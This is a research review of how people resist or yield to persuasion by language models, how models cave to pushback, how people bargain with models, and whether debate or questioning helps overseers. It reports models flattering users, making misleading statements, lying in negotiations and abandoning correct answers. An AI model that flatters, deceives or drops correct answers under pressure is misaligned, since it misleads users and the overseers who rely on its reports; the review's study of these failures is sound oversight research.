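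This experiment also offers a limited check on Tomaino's findings. Jones and colleagues didn't tell people whether their advisor was human, but 94% of those who had GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI. Those who had a human guessed no better than chance, and their guess made no detectable difference to how often they gave way (51% and 47%). But people guessed only at the end, so how the conversations went could have affected their guesses.

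People disagreed openly with human advisors in 39% of conversations, compared with 29% for models. That fits the idea that people argue less with an AI. But the human advisors wrote shorter and weaker arguments, which gave people more to disagree with, and the figure for models includes the three earlier experiments with students.

### Traits and tactics

Jones and colleagues gave the students in the first three experiments a questionnaire about how susceptible they were to persuasion. Of the ten traits tested, only need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys thinking hard, was still linked to resistance after the researchers corrected for testing so many. A student one standard deviation higher on this trait was about four percentage points less likely to give way, a small difference compared with the effect of feedback.

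The effect could have gone the other way, because the elaboration likelihood model predicts that people who think hard will respond more to strong arguments, and many of the language model's arguments were strong. Perhaps thinking helped because each question had an answer that a careful person could work out. On a political issue, the same person might find more to agree with in the language model's arguments.

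Students who had studied more physics, logic or probability got more questions on those subjects right, but they were no harder to talk out of their answers. Few of them had advanced training, so the result doesn't show that a professional physicist would be as easy to persuade.

The researchers also used a model to label the tactics in each of the 3,563 conversations. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 succeeded more often in conversations where they flattered the person, with remarks such as "great logic!". But the flattery may have followed the success, because an advisor might congratulate someone it had already persuaded. To reduce this problem, Jones and colleagues looked only at the advisor's first message and accounted for what the person had written before it. Flattery in that message was still associated with 2.5 times the odds of success, which means, for example, a success rate of about 85% instead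 of 70%.

That is still a correlation. Flattery also can't be the main source of a model's influence, because GPT-5 was very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

Advisors who appealed to experts or research were less likely to succeed, as were those who used phrases such as "I see why you'd think that, but...". Such phrases may be a symptom of resistance, since an advisor only needs them after someone has objected. Neither link remained clear when the researchers considered the tactics together, but flattery and misleading statements still predicted success.

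### People who refused to be persuaded

A person can also resist by dismissing the source. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on their own analysis of the transcripts from DebunkBot, the GPT-4 Turbo system that Costello and colleagues used in 2024 to argue people out of conspiracy theories. They wanted to know how some participants, particularly those most invested in a theory, had resisted it.

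Earlier research mostly looked at how people trust a machine more when they see human qualities in it, but Wardle and colleagues found that people also saw human faults in the chatbot and used them as reasons to ignore its arguments. Some thought it naive or gullible. One participant told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Others argued that liberals had programmed all AI chatbots.

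Another participant wrote, "I can't argue with a computer," and gave up on the conversation. Tomaino's participants also saw little point in arguing with an AI, but they became more open to its view. Strength of belief may explain the difference. Someone with a mild preference for morning exercise loses nothing by going along with a chatbot they can't persuade, while someone committed to a conspiracy theory can decide it isn't worth listening to.

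Wardle and colleagues quote these remarks as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common such reactions were or whether the reactions caused the resistance. Someone who had already decided not to change their mind might insult the chatbot to end the conversation. The researchers also say that an angry exchange could strengthen the belief it was supposed to weaken, which would be a reason to follow up with the people who resist instead of just counting them as unpersuaded.

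If the theories were false, these people's suspicion of the chatbot kept them wrong when they argued with DebunkBot. The same suspicion would have helped them resist the version of GPT-4o that Costello and colleagues later told to promote conspiracy theories. Dismissing the source doesn't depend on whether the argument is good, so it lowers both the harmful and helpful flip rates.

### Teaching people how models work

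Training people might give them a better basis for resistance than general suspicion. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested LLMimic, a tutorial in which people play a language model in training. They predict the next word in a text, learn to imitate example answers, and choose between responses to earn a reward, as a model does in RLHF. The tutorial also shows them how a model can learn to use emotional appeals and tailor its messages to the person.

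The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults either to the tutorial or to a video about the history of AI. Everyone then dealt with a model that was trying to influence them, in one of three situations:

- It asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children.
- It tried to get money out of them by any means, without offering a cause.
- It helped them to book a hotel while promoting certain hotels as "featured".

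The model succeeded if the person paid or chose a promoted hotel. Across the three situations, the odds of success were 42% lower among people who had done the tutorial than among those who had watched the video. If the model had succeeded with half of the video group, it would have succeeded with about 37% of the tutorial group. The evidence is weak (p = 0.045), and the true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 66%.

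It is also unclear why the tutorial made people harder to influence. People who had done it rated their own understanding of AI higher, but these ratings don't measure what they knew. Their trust in AI fell, but it fell by a similar amount among people who had watched the video, so reduced trust probably doesn't explain the tutorial's effect.

Some details suggest that the tutorial made people more discerning and not just more suspicious. Among those who paid, the tutorial group gave more on average to the charity ($72 compared with $63) and less to the model with no cause ($43 compared with $61). In the hotel task, the tutorial group spent longer with the model and rated it as more ethical than the other group. But the payment averages leave out everyone who refused, so they can't show that the tutorial directed people's money towards the better cause. Fewer people gave to the charity after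 the tutorial, which is hard to call an improvement in judgment.

None of the three situations had a correct answer, so Fan and colleagues could not measure flip rates. Cheng and colleagues' results on medical questions show why this matters. Reading the models' analyses raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points, because people corrected many more answers than they spoiled. If a tutorial had lowered the odds of both kinds of change by 42%, people would have kept more of their correct answers, but the overall gain would have shrunk to about eight points. To improve on that, a tutorial would have to make people harder to persuade mainly when the model is wrong. Researchers could test this by following the tutorial with questions that have known answers and a model that argues for both right and wrong ones.

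## What the model does when a person pushes back

Ordinary assistants often give way when a person objects to their answer, sometimes even when the answer was right. A model caves when it drops a position because the person objected, without a good reason to drop it. For example, a model caves if it abandons a correct sum because someone wrote "I don't think so", but not if it corrects its arithmetic after someone points out an error.

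### Models with a side to hold

How easily a model gives in depends partly on its instructions. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, for example, researchers told ChatGPT to persuade people to adopt the consensus view of academic economists, using whatever arguments, tone and style would work best. Giving in would have meant failing. GPT-5 had a similar task in experiments by Jones and colleagues, and never conceded.

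An ordinary assistant has no position to defend. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), three models of differing ability played users who tried to persuade 13 assistants. When the assistants started out neutral, even the weaker persuaders were highly effective, and the success rates of the strongest and weakest differed by only 6.3 percentage points. The persuader's skill mattered more when the assistant had a position to defend.

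Training on human approval can encourage a model to give in when a person pushes back. Suppose a user wrongly insists that the model has made a mistake, and a rater compares two replies. In one, the model apologises and agrees. In the other, it politely explains why the user is wrong. A rater who shares the user's mistake, or finds agreement more pleasant, will prefer the apology. If enough raters do this, RLHF will train the model to agree.

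Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found it across models trained with RLHF and traced it partly to biases in people's preferences. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites evidence that sycophancy increases with model size and with RLHF.

Training a model to be pleasant can have a similar effect. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, researchers trained models to sound warmer, then asked them questions, some of which included a wrong answer the user claimed to believe. On those questions, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the original models'. It was also 6.8 points higher on questions without a stated belief, so only about four of the 11 points reflect a greater readiness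 to agree.

### Arguments in which the model moved more

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues measured how much the person and the model each changed position in the same argument. They recruited 266 Americans and assigned each person one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. A control group read a static message opposing their view and could search the web. The others argued for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to take the opposite side. In one of the two chatbot groups, GPT-4o also had information about the person, including their initial opinion and reasons for it.

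The table shows the average change on a five-point scale, counting movement in either direction.

| Group | Change in the person's opinion | Change in the model's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Static message | 0.75 | – |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

Neither chatbot changed people's opinions significantly more than the static message did. The model's stated opinion moved towards the person's, though on average it ended up closer to neutral and did not switch sides. The gap between person and model narrowed without either crossing over in 133 of the 166 conversations. The model moved further in 89 of those 133, the person in 36, and both moved equally in eight.

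GPT-4o was told to take a side and still moved away from it, so such an instruction evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will keep to its side. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the shift came from people's objections. Jiang and colleagues asked the model to rate its opinion after the conversation. GPT-4o might give a fairly moderate rating after any discussion that covers both sides, or it might treat the request as a sign that it no longer has to argue its assigned side. To find out, the researchers would have needed a comparison group in which people discussed the topic with the model without disagreeing.

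It's also unclear whether the model was caving when it changed its position, because these topics have no correct answers and a good objection is a reason to moderate a view. Appeals to emotion preceded a shift in the model's position 40% of the time. One participant said that selling people's precise location data felt "dystopian", and GPT-4o moved towards that person's view. The remark contains little argument, but how people feel about being tracked is relevant to whether companies should be allowed to sell the data.

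People noticed only part of the change. With the standard chatbot, they thought the gap had narrowed by about 29% of the scale, but it had narrowed by about 44%. The two figures come from different scales, so the comparison is rough. Someone who doesn't realise the model has moved towards their view may mistake its agreement for an independent opinion.

### Giving up correct answers

When a question has a known answer, it is easier to tell whether a model should have held firm. In an early test, *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (Wang, Yue and Sun, 2023) used problems that ChatGPT could solve and had a second copy of ChatGPT, playing the user, argue for a wrong solution. In one problem, four friends shared seven pizzas, each cut into eight slices, and ChatGPT correctly answered that each friend gets 14 slices. The simulated user replied that seven such pizzas have 14 slices in total,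 so each friend gets four, and ChatGPT apologised for its supposed mistake.

ChatGPT gave up between 22% and over 70% of its correct solutions, depending on the test. Uncertainty didn't fully explain this, since the model also gave way on 35% of the mathematics problems that it solved correctly in every repeated attempt. These results are for a 2023 model, and GPT-4 already did better at the time.

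Newer models still give up correct answers. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published a report on what AI models tell people about climate change. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models. They began with simple disagreement, then claimed to be experts and finally made up evidence. Every model abandoned some of its correct answers, and some endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

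*AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. Lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason, since *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that the models were 88% to 96% accurate on established climate facts, depending on the test.

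About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first objection. Most of the changes were therefore caving in the strict sense, because the person had not yet offered any evidence, even made-up evidence. If every answer the researchers challenged was correct at first, the models gave up about a third of them in total and about a quarter at the first objection.

Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, points out that the report names only two of the 15 models and gives no separate results for any of them, so readers can't tell which gave way most. Illingworth tried the same kinds of pressure in 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and only ChatGPT gave way. That is too few conversations to rank the three, but the result suggests that an average over 15 models may not describe the one a particular person uses.

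Researchers at the University of Arizona found much lower rates in seven older models. They wrote 100 false statements, such as "Cheese is green", and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation. Hedrih (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* that the models affirmed the false statement in between 0.08% and 12.3% of their responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, with four of 5,000 responses, and GPT-3.5 had the highest. GPT-3.5 affirmed three of the 100 statements the first time and 18 the fiftieth time. In some conversations it switched back and forth, so the final answer depended on when the repetition stopped.

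The two studies measured different things, which may explain much of the gap. The Arizona percentages count every response, so a model that held firm 49 times and gave in once would score only 2%. Many of the statements were also obviously false, and the user in this test repeated them without giving reasons. In a second test, the user's messages grew more argumentative and ended in insults. DeepSeek-R1 appeared the easiest to persuade, but the University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* attributes this mostly to sarcastic replies that the researchers couldn't interpret reliably.

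Models differ greatly in how they respond to the same objection. Alnasser and colleagues gave 14 models challenges such as "That's completely false" and collected 32,340 replies. The models kept their original claim in 65% of the replies, softened it in 18%, and dropped or replaced it in about 17%. GPT-5.2 dropped or replaced its claim in 0.8% of its replies, compared with 40% for a small DeepSeek model. The replies cover facts, explanations and advice, and the totals don't separate good answers from bad ones. GPT-5.2's low figure could mean that its answers were nearly always sound or that it rarely drops a wrong claim.

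The climate and Arizona studies can't settle that question for their models either. The climate researchers challenged correct answers and the Arizona researchers repeated false statements, so a model that never changed its position would have done perfectly on both tests.

### What a concession is worth

When a person objects and the model replies that they are right, the reply is evidence for the person's view only if the model concedes more often when the person is right than when they are wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the concession is worth:

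odds of being right after a concession = odds before × (concession rate when right / concession rate when wrong)

When a person pushes back, the model's response can help them judge whether they are right, whether it concedes or holds firm. Suppose, for illustration, that a person has 200 disagreements with a model and is right in half of them. The model concedes in 90% of the cases where the person is right and 30% of those where they are wrong. It therefore concedes 120 times, and the person is right in 90 of those cases, or 75%. The model holds firm in the other 80, and the person is right in only ten of those, or 12.5%.

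Suppose a person is right in 100 arguments and wrong in another 100, and the model concedes 90% of the time in both cases. The person is right in 90 of the 180 arguments the model concedes, so the chance that they are right after a concession is 50%, the same as before. They may feel they have won the argument, but the model would have been just as likely to concede if they had been wrong.

A model that never concedes is equally uninformative. It holds firm in all 200 disagreements, including the half in which the person is right, so its firmness gives the person no reason to doubt themselves. Its arguments may still contain something the person can check, and an overseer may be able to draw out a contradiction by probing.

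Most models fall somewhere between these extremes. The versions in the table are based on the model from the first example, with some caving or some stubbornness added. The caving version gives in half the time when the original would have held firm, and the stubborn version holds firm half the time when the original would have conceded.

| Model | Concedes when the person is right | Concedes when the person is wrong | Chance the person is right after a concession | Chance the person is right after a refusal |
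|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| With some caving | 95% | 65% | 59% | 12.5% |
| With some stubbornness | 45% | 15% | 75% | 39% |
| Always concedes | 100% | 100% | 50% | – |
| Never concedes | 0% | 0% | – | 50% |

In this example, a model's tendency to cave makes its concessions less informative but leaves its refusals as informative as before. If a model that caves easily still holds firm, its refusal is worth taking seriously. Stubbornness makes refusals less informative, but a concession from a stubborn model remains good evidence.

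How much a concession means also depends on how likely the person was to be right beforehand. If the model knows much more than they do, they may be right in only one disagreement in ten. If the original model then conceded, the person's chance of being right would rise from 10% to only 25%, so they would probably still be wrong.

When a model has a side to defend, a concession can be strong evidence that the person arguing with it is right. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, models conceded 11% of the time when defending a falsehood and almost never when defending the truth. If the person started with a 50% chance of being right, a concession would have raised that chance to about 99%. A refusal would have lowered it only to about 47%, because the models rarely conceded even when defending a falsehood.

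*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) measures how often models give way in ordinary conversations, both when their first answer was right and when it was wrong. Kim and Khashabi gave eight models multiple-choice questions and challenged each answer with a conflicting one from another model. The first answer was right in about half the cases, and whenever it was wrong, the challenge was right. Models were more likely to give way when the challenge included detailed reasoning, even if that reasoning led to a wrong conclusion. Casual remarks such as "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" swayed them more than formal critiques did, even when the remarks offered little or no justification.

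Objections that offer no alternative answer have had mixed results. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), one model had 169 correct answers before researchers asked "Are you sure?" It then corrected seven wrong answers and changed two right ones to wrong ones. Another model seemed to treat the question as a sign of a mistake, even when its answer was right. *Not One Belief* found that empty challenges led models to abandon correct answers but not to fix wrong ones. Anyone who uses "Are you sure?" as a test needs to know how their model responds to it, which they could find out by trying it on questions they can already answer.

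A model that keeps its original claim can still leave the person thinking it has conceded, which has the same effect as conceding. Alnasser and colleagues found an apology in a third of the replies they collected, but 59% of the apologetic replies kept the original claim. When people challenged health advice, the models often referred them to someone else, such as a doctor, which neither defends the advice nor withdraws it. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), people rated a statement's accuracy before and after reading a model's response to it. The responses tested included some that disagreed indirectly or mixed disagreement with affirmation, and most forms of disagreement did not reliably convey that the statement was inaccurate.

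Asking the question differently may remove some of the pressure to agree. Kim and Khashabi found that models were less likely to choose a challenger's answer when they compared it side by side with their own than when it came as a user's reply. A person could therefore start a new conversation and ask the model to compare the two answers, without saying which is theirs. This can't help if the model would accept the false answer even without that pressure. In a similar test, the Arizona researchers showed seven models their own false responses in new conversations. Four models corrected every error, but, as Hedrih reports, Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its four.

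## Negotiating against a model

A person who gets a model to give way on a price gets a better deal and doesn't have to work out whether they were right, as they would after an argument about a fact. Companies already use models in some negotiations. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) notes that Walmart uses chatbots to negotiate prices and terms with suppliers, and *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025) describes buyers using AI to negotiate for non-critical purchases.

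### Reservation values and surplus

A negotiation usually has no true answer, but each side has a reservation value. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) defines the total surplus as the buyer's reservation value minus the seller's. Suppose a buyer values a desk at $100, the seller's cost is $60, and they agree on $70. Of the $40 surplus, the buyer gets $30, a share of 75%, and the seller gets $10.

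Any price between $60 and $100 leaves both of them better off than no sale. If the buyer talks the seller down to $55, the seller has gone below their reservation value and loses $5. A seller who accepts $62 gets only a small share of the surplus and may have bargained badly, but they are still $2 better off than if they had kept the desk.

Most experiments report average shares or earnings, which can hide this difference. If sellers get 40% of the surplus on average, all of them may have stayed above their limit, or a few may have sold at a loss while others did very well.

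### Bargaining with a model for money

*Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) describes mixed evidence on whether people negotiate with AI as they do with each other. It lists *Haggling with a bot* (Chen and Huang, 2026) among the studies that found a close resemblance, and the experiment by Fu and colleagues among those that found important differences.

In Chen and Huang's experiment, people played retailers and negotiated a wholesale price and an order quantity with a model playing the supplier. According to the summary by Fu and colleagues, the outcomes mostly resembled those that earlier research had found between people. The model secured higher wholesale prices and more of the surplus only when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides were limited to exchanging structured offers. Fluent argument is unlikely to explain this advantage,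 because structured offers leave no room for it. The model may just have been better at working out what to ask for.

Fu and colleagues had 78 people, mostly students at the University of Osaka, divide 100 points in each of ten rounds. A third of them bargained with each other, and the rest bargained with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Those who faced the model knew which model it was. Everyone received 500 yen, plus 40 yen for each point they earned in one randomly chosen round.

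The first mover proposed a split. The second mover could accept it or make a counterproposal, which the first mover could accept or answer with a final offer. If the second mover rejected the final offer, both got nothing. Each rejection reduced the first mover's points to 60% of their previous value and the second mover's to 40%.

If both players care only about points, these rules determine the second mover's reservation value. At the last stage, the first mover could keep nearly all 100 points, which by then would be worth 36 to them (100 × 0.6 × 0.6). To settle before then, the second mover would have to offer them 60 points at the second stage, which are also worth 36. That would leave the second mover with 40 points, worth 16. The second mover should therefore accept any opening offer above 16.

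Hardly anyone offered that little. The table gives the results for the three groups. In the last group, people had a 50% chance of being paid what the model had earned in the same role against another participant, instead of their own earnings. So the points a person gave to the model could become someone else's pay.

| | Human opponent | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 with earnings that could go to a person |
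|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Opening offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Rounds that ended without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
| People's average earnings as first mover | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| People's average earnings as second mover | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

People offered GPT-5.4 less than they offered each other. They proposed an equal split in 27 of 130 opening offers to a human, but in 9 of 130 to the model. When they moved second, they were about equally willing to accept a low offer from either. They were more willing to accept a low offer from the model when its earnings could go to a person, but they didn't offer it significantly more.

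Neither people nor the model clearly came out ahead. When people moved first, they asked to keep about 62 points on average, while GPT-5.4 nearly always asked for 60. The model accepted 85% of people's opening offers, and people accepted 86% of the model's. Averaged over both roles, people earned about 46 or 47 points a round against GPT-5.4 and 45 against each other. Each group had only 26 people, so these small differences are less certain than you would expect from the number of rounds.

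Both sides also rejected offers they should have accepted to maximize their own payoff. Someone who rejects an offer of 40 cannot do better later, because even all 100 points would be worth only 40 to them at the second stage. People rejected 18 of GPT-5.4's 130 opening offers, and each time they then proposed a deal worth less to them than the one they had refused. GPT-5.4 rejected 20 of people's opening offers and also proposed a deal worth less to itself every time. Its counterproposals left it with 42 points on average, which were worth about 17 at the second stage.

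Even when researchers can calculate a person's reservation value, they can't simply mark the refusal of a better offer as wrong, because the person may willingly give up a few points to avoid rewarding unfairness. People who faced a human were more likely than those who faced a model to say that they had rejected or retaliated against unfairness.

### What the label "AI" costs

GPT-5.4 also behaved differently from a person, for example by offering 40 almost every time. The smaller offers people made to it could therefore partly reflect what they had learned about it in earlier rounds. To isolate the effect of believing that an opponent is AI, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) used only human players in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*. They put 2,234 people in the United States into groups of three and told them that some of the other players were AI. Players saw their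 opponents' labels but not their own, so people labelled as AI had no reason to act differently.

Each group of three had up to two minutes to divide 12 points, and any two players could agree on a split and leave out the third. They played ten rounds, one of which determined their bonus. In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less than those labelled as human. They were part of the final deal in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for players labelled as human. But about 71% of the earnings gap came from getting fewer points in the deals they joined. Players labelled as AI got less even when all three players agreed to a deal.

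The penalty started with the opening offers. When players labelled as human faced one opponent of each kind, they offered 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the supposed AI, a cut of more than a quarter. The cut was 8% in the experiment by Fu and colleagues. Being able to favour one opponent over the other may explain some of the difference, because the gap in offers was smaller when both opponents had the same label.

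The penalty was only slightly smaller when the AI was described as acting for a human (14.8 pence a round) than when it was described as independent (16.0 pence). Fu and colleagues likewise found that people didn't offer a model significantly more when its earnings could go to someone else. A person who sends an AI to bargain for them may therefore get worse terms, even if it bargains as well as they would.

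These experiments suggest that people don't negotiate more softly with an AI, even though they are less inclined to argue back when they think they are facing one. People can be stingy with an AI and still be easily persuaded by it, because they can keep points from it without answering its arguments.

### Trained negotiators against GPT-5

The point-splitting games left little or no room for persuasion. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), business students at an American university negotiated with GPT-5 in free text at the end of a negotiation course. They received course credit and feedback and could win money in a lottery.

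In the first exercise, the students were selling a small property to GPT-5, and only the price was negotiable. About 92% of 89 sessions ended in a deal. In the 68 sessions that Zhu and colleagues used for their main analysis, the students got 39.7% of the surplus and GPT-5 got 60.3%. In about half of those sessions, GPT-5 had extra software that kept private notes on the students' priorities and planned each message. GPT-5 got significantly more than the students with or without this software.

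The students were always the sellers, so they may have done worse than GPT-5 because of their role rather than their skill. Zhu and colleagues also had models haggle with each other over a contractor's price, and their estimates imply that one of the two roles would get about 62% of the surplus even if both models were equally skilled. If the buyer had a similar advantage in the property sale, that advantage could account for the whole gap between the students and GPT-5. Having students sell to other students would have shown how much of the gap was due to GPT-5.

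The second exercise was a negotiation over a job offer, with students randomly assigned to be the recruiter or the candidate. The two sides had to agree on the salary, bonus, start date, location and several other terms. They could increase the total surplus by trading concessions, for instance if the candidate cared more about location and the recruiter cared more about the start date. The students had just been coached on this kind of negotiation, and GPT-5 had the planning software. About 93% of the 55 sessions ended in a deal. In the 40 sessions analysed, the students got 53.8% of the surplus, which was not significantly more than GPT-5's 46.2%.

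The coaching may not explain the better result, because the students also had a different task, took turns in both roles as a group and worked at home instead of in class. The shares also don't measure how good the deals were, since 54% of a small surplus can be worth less than 46% of a large one.

Talks with an earlier model broke down far more often. In *Negotiating with LLMS* (2023), only about 60% of people's negotiations with the model ended in a deal. People broke off about 20%, and in the rest, one side suggested giving up and the other agreed. In one exchange, the person was willing to agree at $12,000, but the model's final offer was $34,000. The bargaining tasks differed, so the higher deal rates in later experiments don't prove that models have got better at reaching agreement.

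A high deal rate can also be a bad sign. To select models for their other tests, Zhu and colleagues had copies of each candidate negotiate the sale of a site. The buyer wanted to use the site freely, but the seller would sell only if its current use continued, so no price could satisfy both. Of 232 models, 83 failed to walk away at least once in six attempts.

Some of the models that passed this test still accepted deals that were worse for them than no deal. GPT-4.1 with the planning software did so in about 10% of its deals with other models when there were several terms to settle. This may have been due more to poor arithmetic than to its opponents' arguments, since it rarely calculated a deal's value correctly. Most of the other models rarely or never accepted such deals.

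### Groups that never met

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared how people and models bargain, but never had them bargain with each other. They divided 216 Americans into groups of three, then gave groups made up entirely of GPT-4o the same starting positions.

Each player had ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, while a chip of any other colour was worth between 10 cents and $1, depending on the player. Someone who valued blue chips at 20 cents could gain by selling them to someone who valued them at 90 cents. Players knew only their own values, and each could propose three trades. People received $4 plus whatever they gained in one of their two games.

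In the three-colour version, groups of people achieved 59% of the largest surplus possible without leaving anyone worse off, and groups of GPT-4o copies achieved 62%. People proposed trades that looked fair, but others rejected them more often. GPT-4o proposed trades that gave away more of the gain, and the other copies usually accepted.

These results don't show who would gain if a person negotiated with GPT-4o. Its generous proposals might leave more for the person, or the person might reject trades that another copy of GPT-4o would have accepted. Acceptance rates are also a poor measure of success. A third kind of player, a program written for this game, estimated the other players' values from their replies. Its groups achieved up to 80% of the possible surplus by making self-interested proposals that others often rejected.

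### What an overseer can learn from bargaining

A person can end up accepting a deal worse than their reservation value in two ways. Suppose the motorcycle seller could get $900 elsewhere but accepts $850 from a model. They might know that the other buyer is still interested and give in anyway, because they are tired or want to be agreeable. Or the model might have convinced them that the other buyer will drop out, so that $850 seems like the best they can get. Whether the other buyer will drop out is a question of fact, so if the seller was right about it and the model changed their mind, this is a harmful flip in the ordinary sense.

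Models do make false claims of this kind. Zhu and colleagues had models negotiate with each other and used other models to judge how often they lied. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23% when negotiating several terms and 50% when negotiating only a price. Zhu and colleagues suggest that haggling over a price encourages bluffing because it relies on claims the other side can't check, such as those about costs, urgency and rival quotes. An overseer has the same problem when a model defends its work by citing tests the overseer can't run.

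Negotiators can protect themselves by writing down their limit before the talks and changing it only for reasons they can verify. Similarly, before reading a model's defence of its code, an overseer could write down which tests the code must pass. If the model then argues that a test is unnecessary, the overseer can at least see from the list that dropping it would lower the standard they set. None of these experiments tested whether this helps.

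Arguing with a model about a fact differs from negotiating over a price because a compromise can be wrong. Two people who want different prices can meet in the middle, and if the price suits both of them, neither has made a mistake. But suppose an engineer thinks a footbridge can safely hold 50 people and a model estimates 150. If the engineer is right, settling on 100 would be dangerous. An overseer who split the difference would also give a model more influence the more extreme its first answer was.

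Winning a good share of the surplus in a negotiation doesn't show that someone would be good at overseeing a model. The business students did about as well as GPT-5 when negotiating the job offer, but they knew what each term was worth to them. They could decide whether to accept GPT-5's offer without finding out whether it was right about anything.

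## Oversight by questioning one model or by watching two models argue

An overseer who can't tell whether a model's answer is right can question the model or read an argument between two models that defend different answers. Questioning lets the overseer choose what to probe, while in an argument the opposing model may know enough to object. In two recent experiments that compared these methods on questions with known answers, people lost fewer correct answers when they heard two sides.

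### Correct answers lost and mistakes corrected

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as exascale computing and mirror-image molecules. People first said which of two general statements they believed, for instance that humans have built aircraft that fly faster than sound, or that nobody has managed it reliably. They then chose between two narrower statements, in this case that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded exploratory research and lost interest after concluding that such flights weren't viable. After rating their confidence, people either read a three-round debate or questioned a consultant over three rounds, and then answered again. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of the debates and played the consultant, which could be defending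 either statement.

Among the 92 people who read a debate and answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a net loss of two answers. Carro and colleagues report changes of mind as shares of the whole group, but the flip rate h is a share of only those who were right at first. Of the debate readers, 38 were right at first and four of them switched, so h is about 11%. Of the people who questioned a consultant, 41 were right at first and 18 of them switched, so h is 44%.

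The debate readers started ten points lower and so had more mistakes to correct, but that doesn't explain the result. If both groups had started at 50% and kept their observed flip rates, the debate readers would have ended at 62% and the others at 49%.

In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, h among people with mainstream views was about 36% after consultancies and 13% after debates. Of the 232 debate sessions, 149 began with a right ruling, and 20 of these (8.6% of all the sessions) ended with a wrong one. The other rates in the table were calculated from the published accuracies and the share of people who changed their answer.

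| | h after consultancy | h after debate | g after consultancy | g after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | 44% | 11% | 41% | 35% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views | 36% | 13% | 42% | 43% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical views | 25% | 17% | 49% | 46% |

Hearing both sides made little difference to how often people corrected their mistakes. Nearly all the benefit came from people giving up fewer correct answers. This is unusual among the protections in the earlier experiments, since general suspicion of a chatbot makes people less likely to switch to right answers as well as wrong ones.

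The samples are small, though. Four switches out of 38 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 4% to 24%, and 18 out of 41 with anything from 30% to 59%. Rahman and colleagues' 896 sessions came from only 68 people, so they are less informative than sessions with 896 separate people would have been. Among people with sceptical views, the two methods didn't differ significantly.

Questioning a consultant also made people more confident without making them more accurate. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose from 57% to 73% among people who questioned a consultant and from 58% to 68% among people who read a debate. Rahman and colleagues measured the same problem with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. People scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always stating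 50% confidence would have scored 0.25, better than people did after consultancies.

### The second side and the reader's role

The two groups in the comparison by Carro and colleagues differed in two ways. Debate readers saw two sides and could not ask questions, while the other group saw one side and exchanged messages with the model arguing it. If people who question a model start to adopt its view of the problem, the questioning itself could have made that group do worse.

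Rahman and colleagues let people ask questions in both the debates and the consultancies, and debate still worked better. The second debater is therefore the more likely reason for the difference, although people in the debates may also have had more to read and more chances to ask questions.

Older experiments help separate the two explanations, but they used models far weaker than today's best. In 2023, Michael and colleagues also let judges question the speakers in both conditions, and they gave a lone consultant twice the space to keep the amount of text comparable. When people argued, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. The figures were 78% and 80% when GPT-4 argued instead, which is no detectable difference.

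GPT-4's weakness as a liar may explain this, since a second advocate can't add much if the first rarely misleads the judge. Judges were right in 87% of the consultancies where GPT-4 defended the wrong answer, and in only 74% of those where it defended the right one. Human consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have given itself away by lying badly, or by making a good case for the other side when the judge pressed it.

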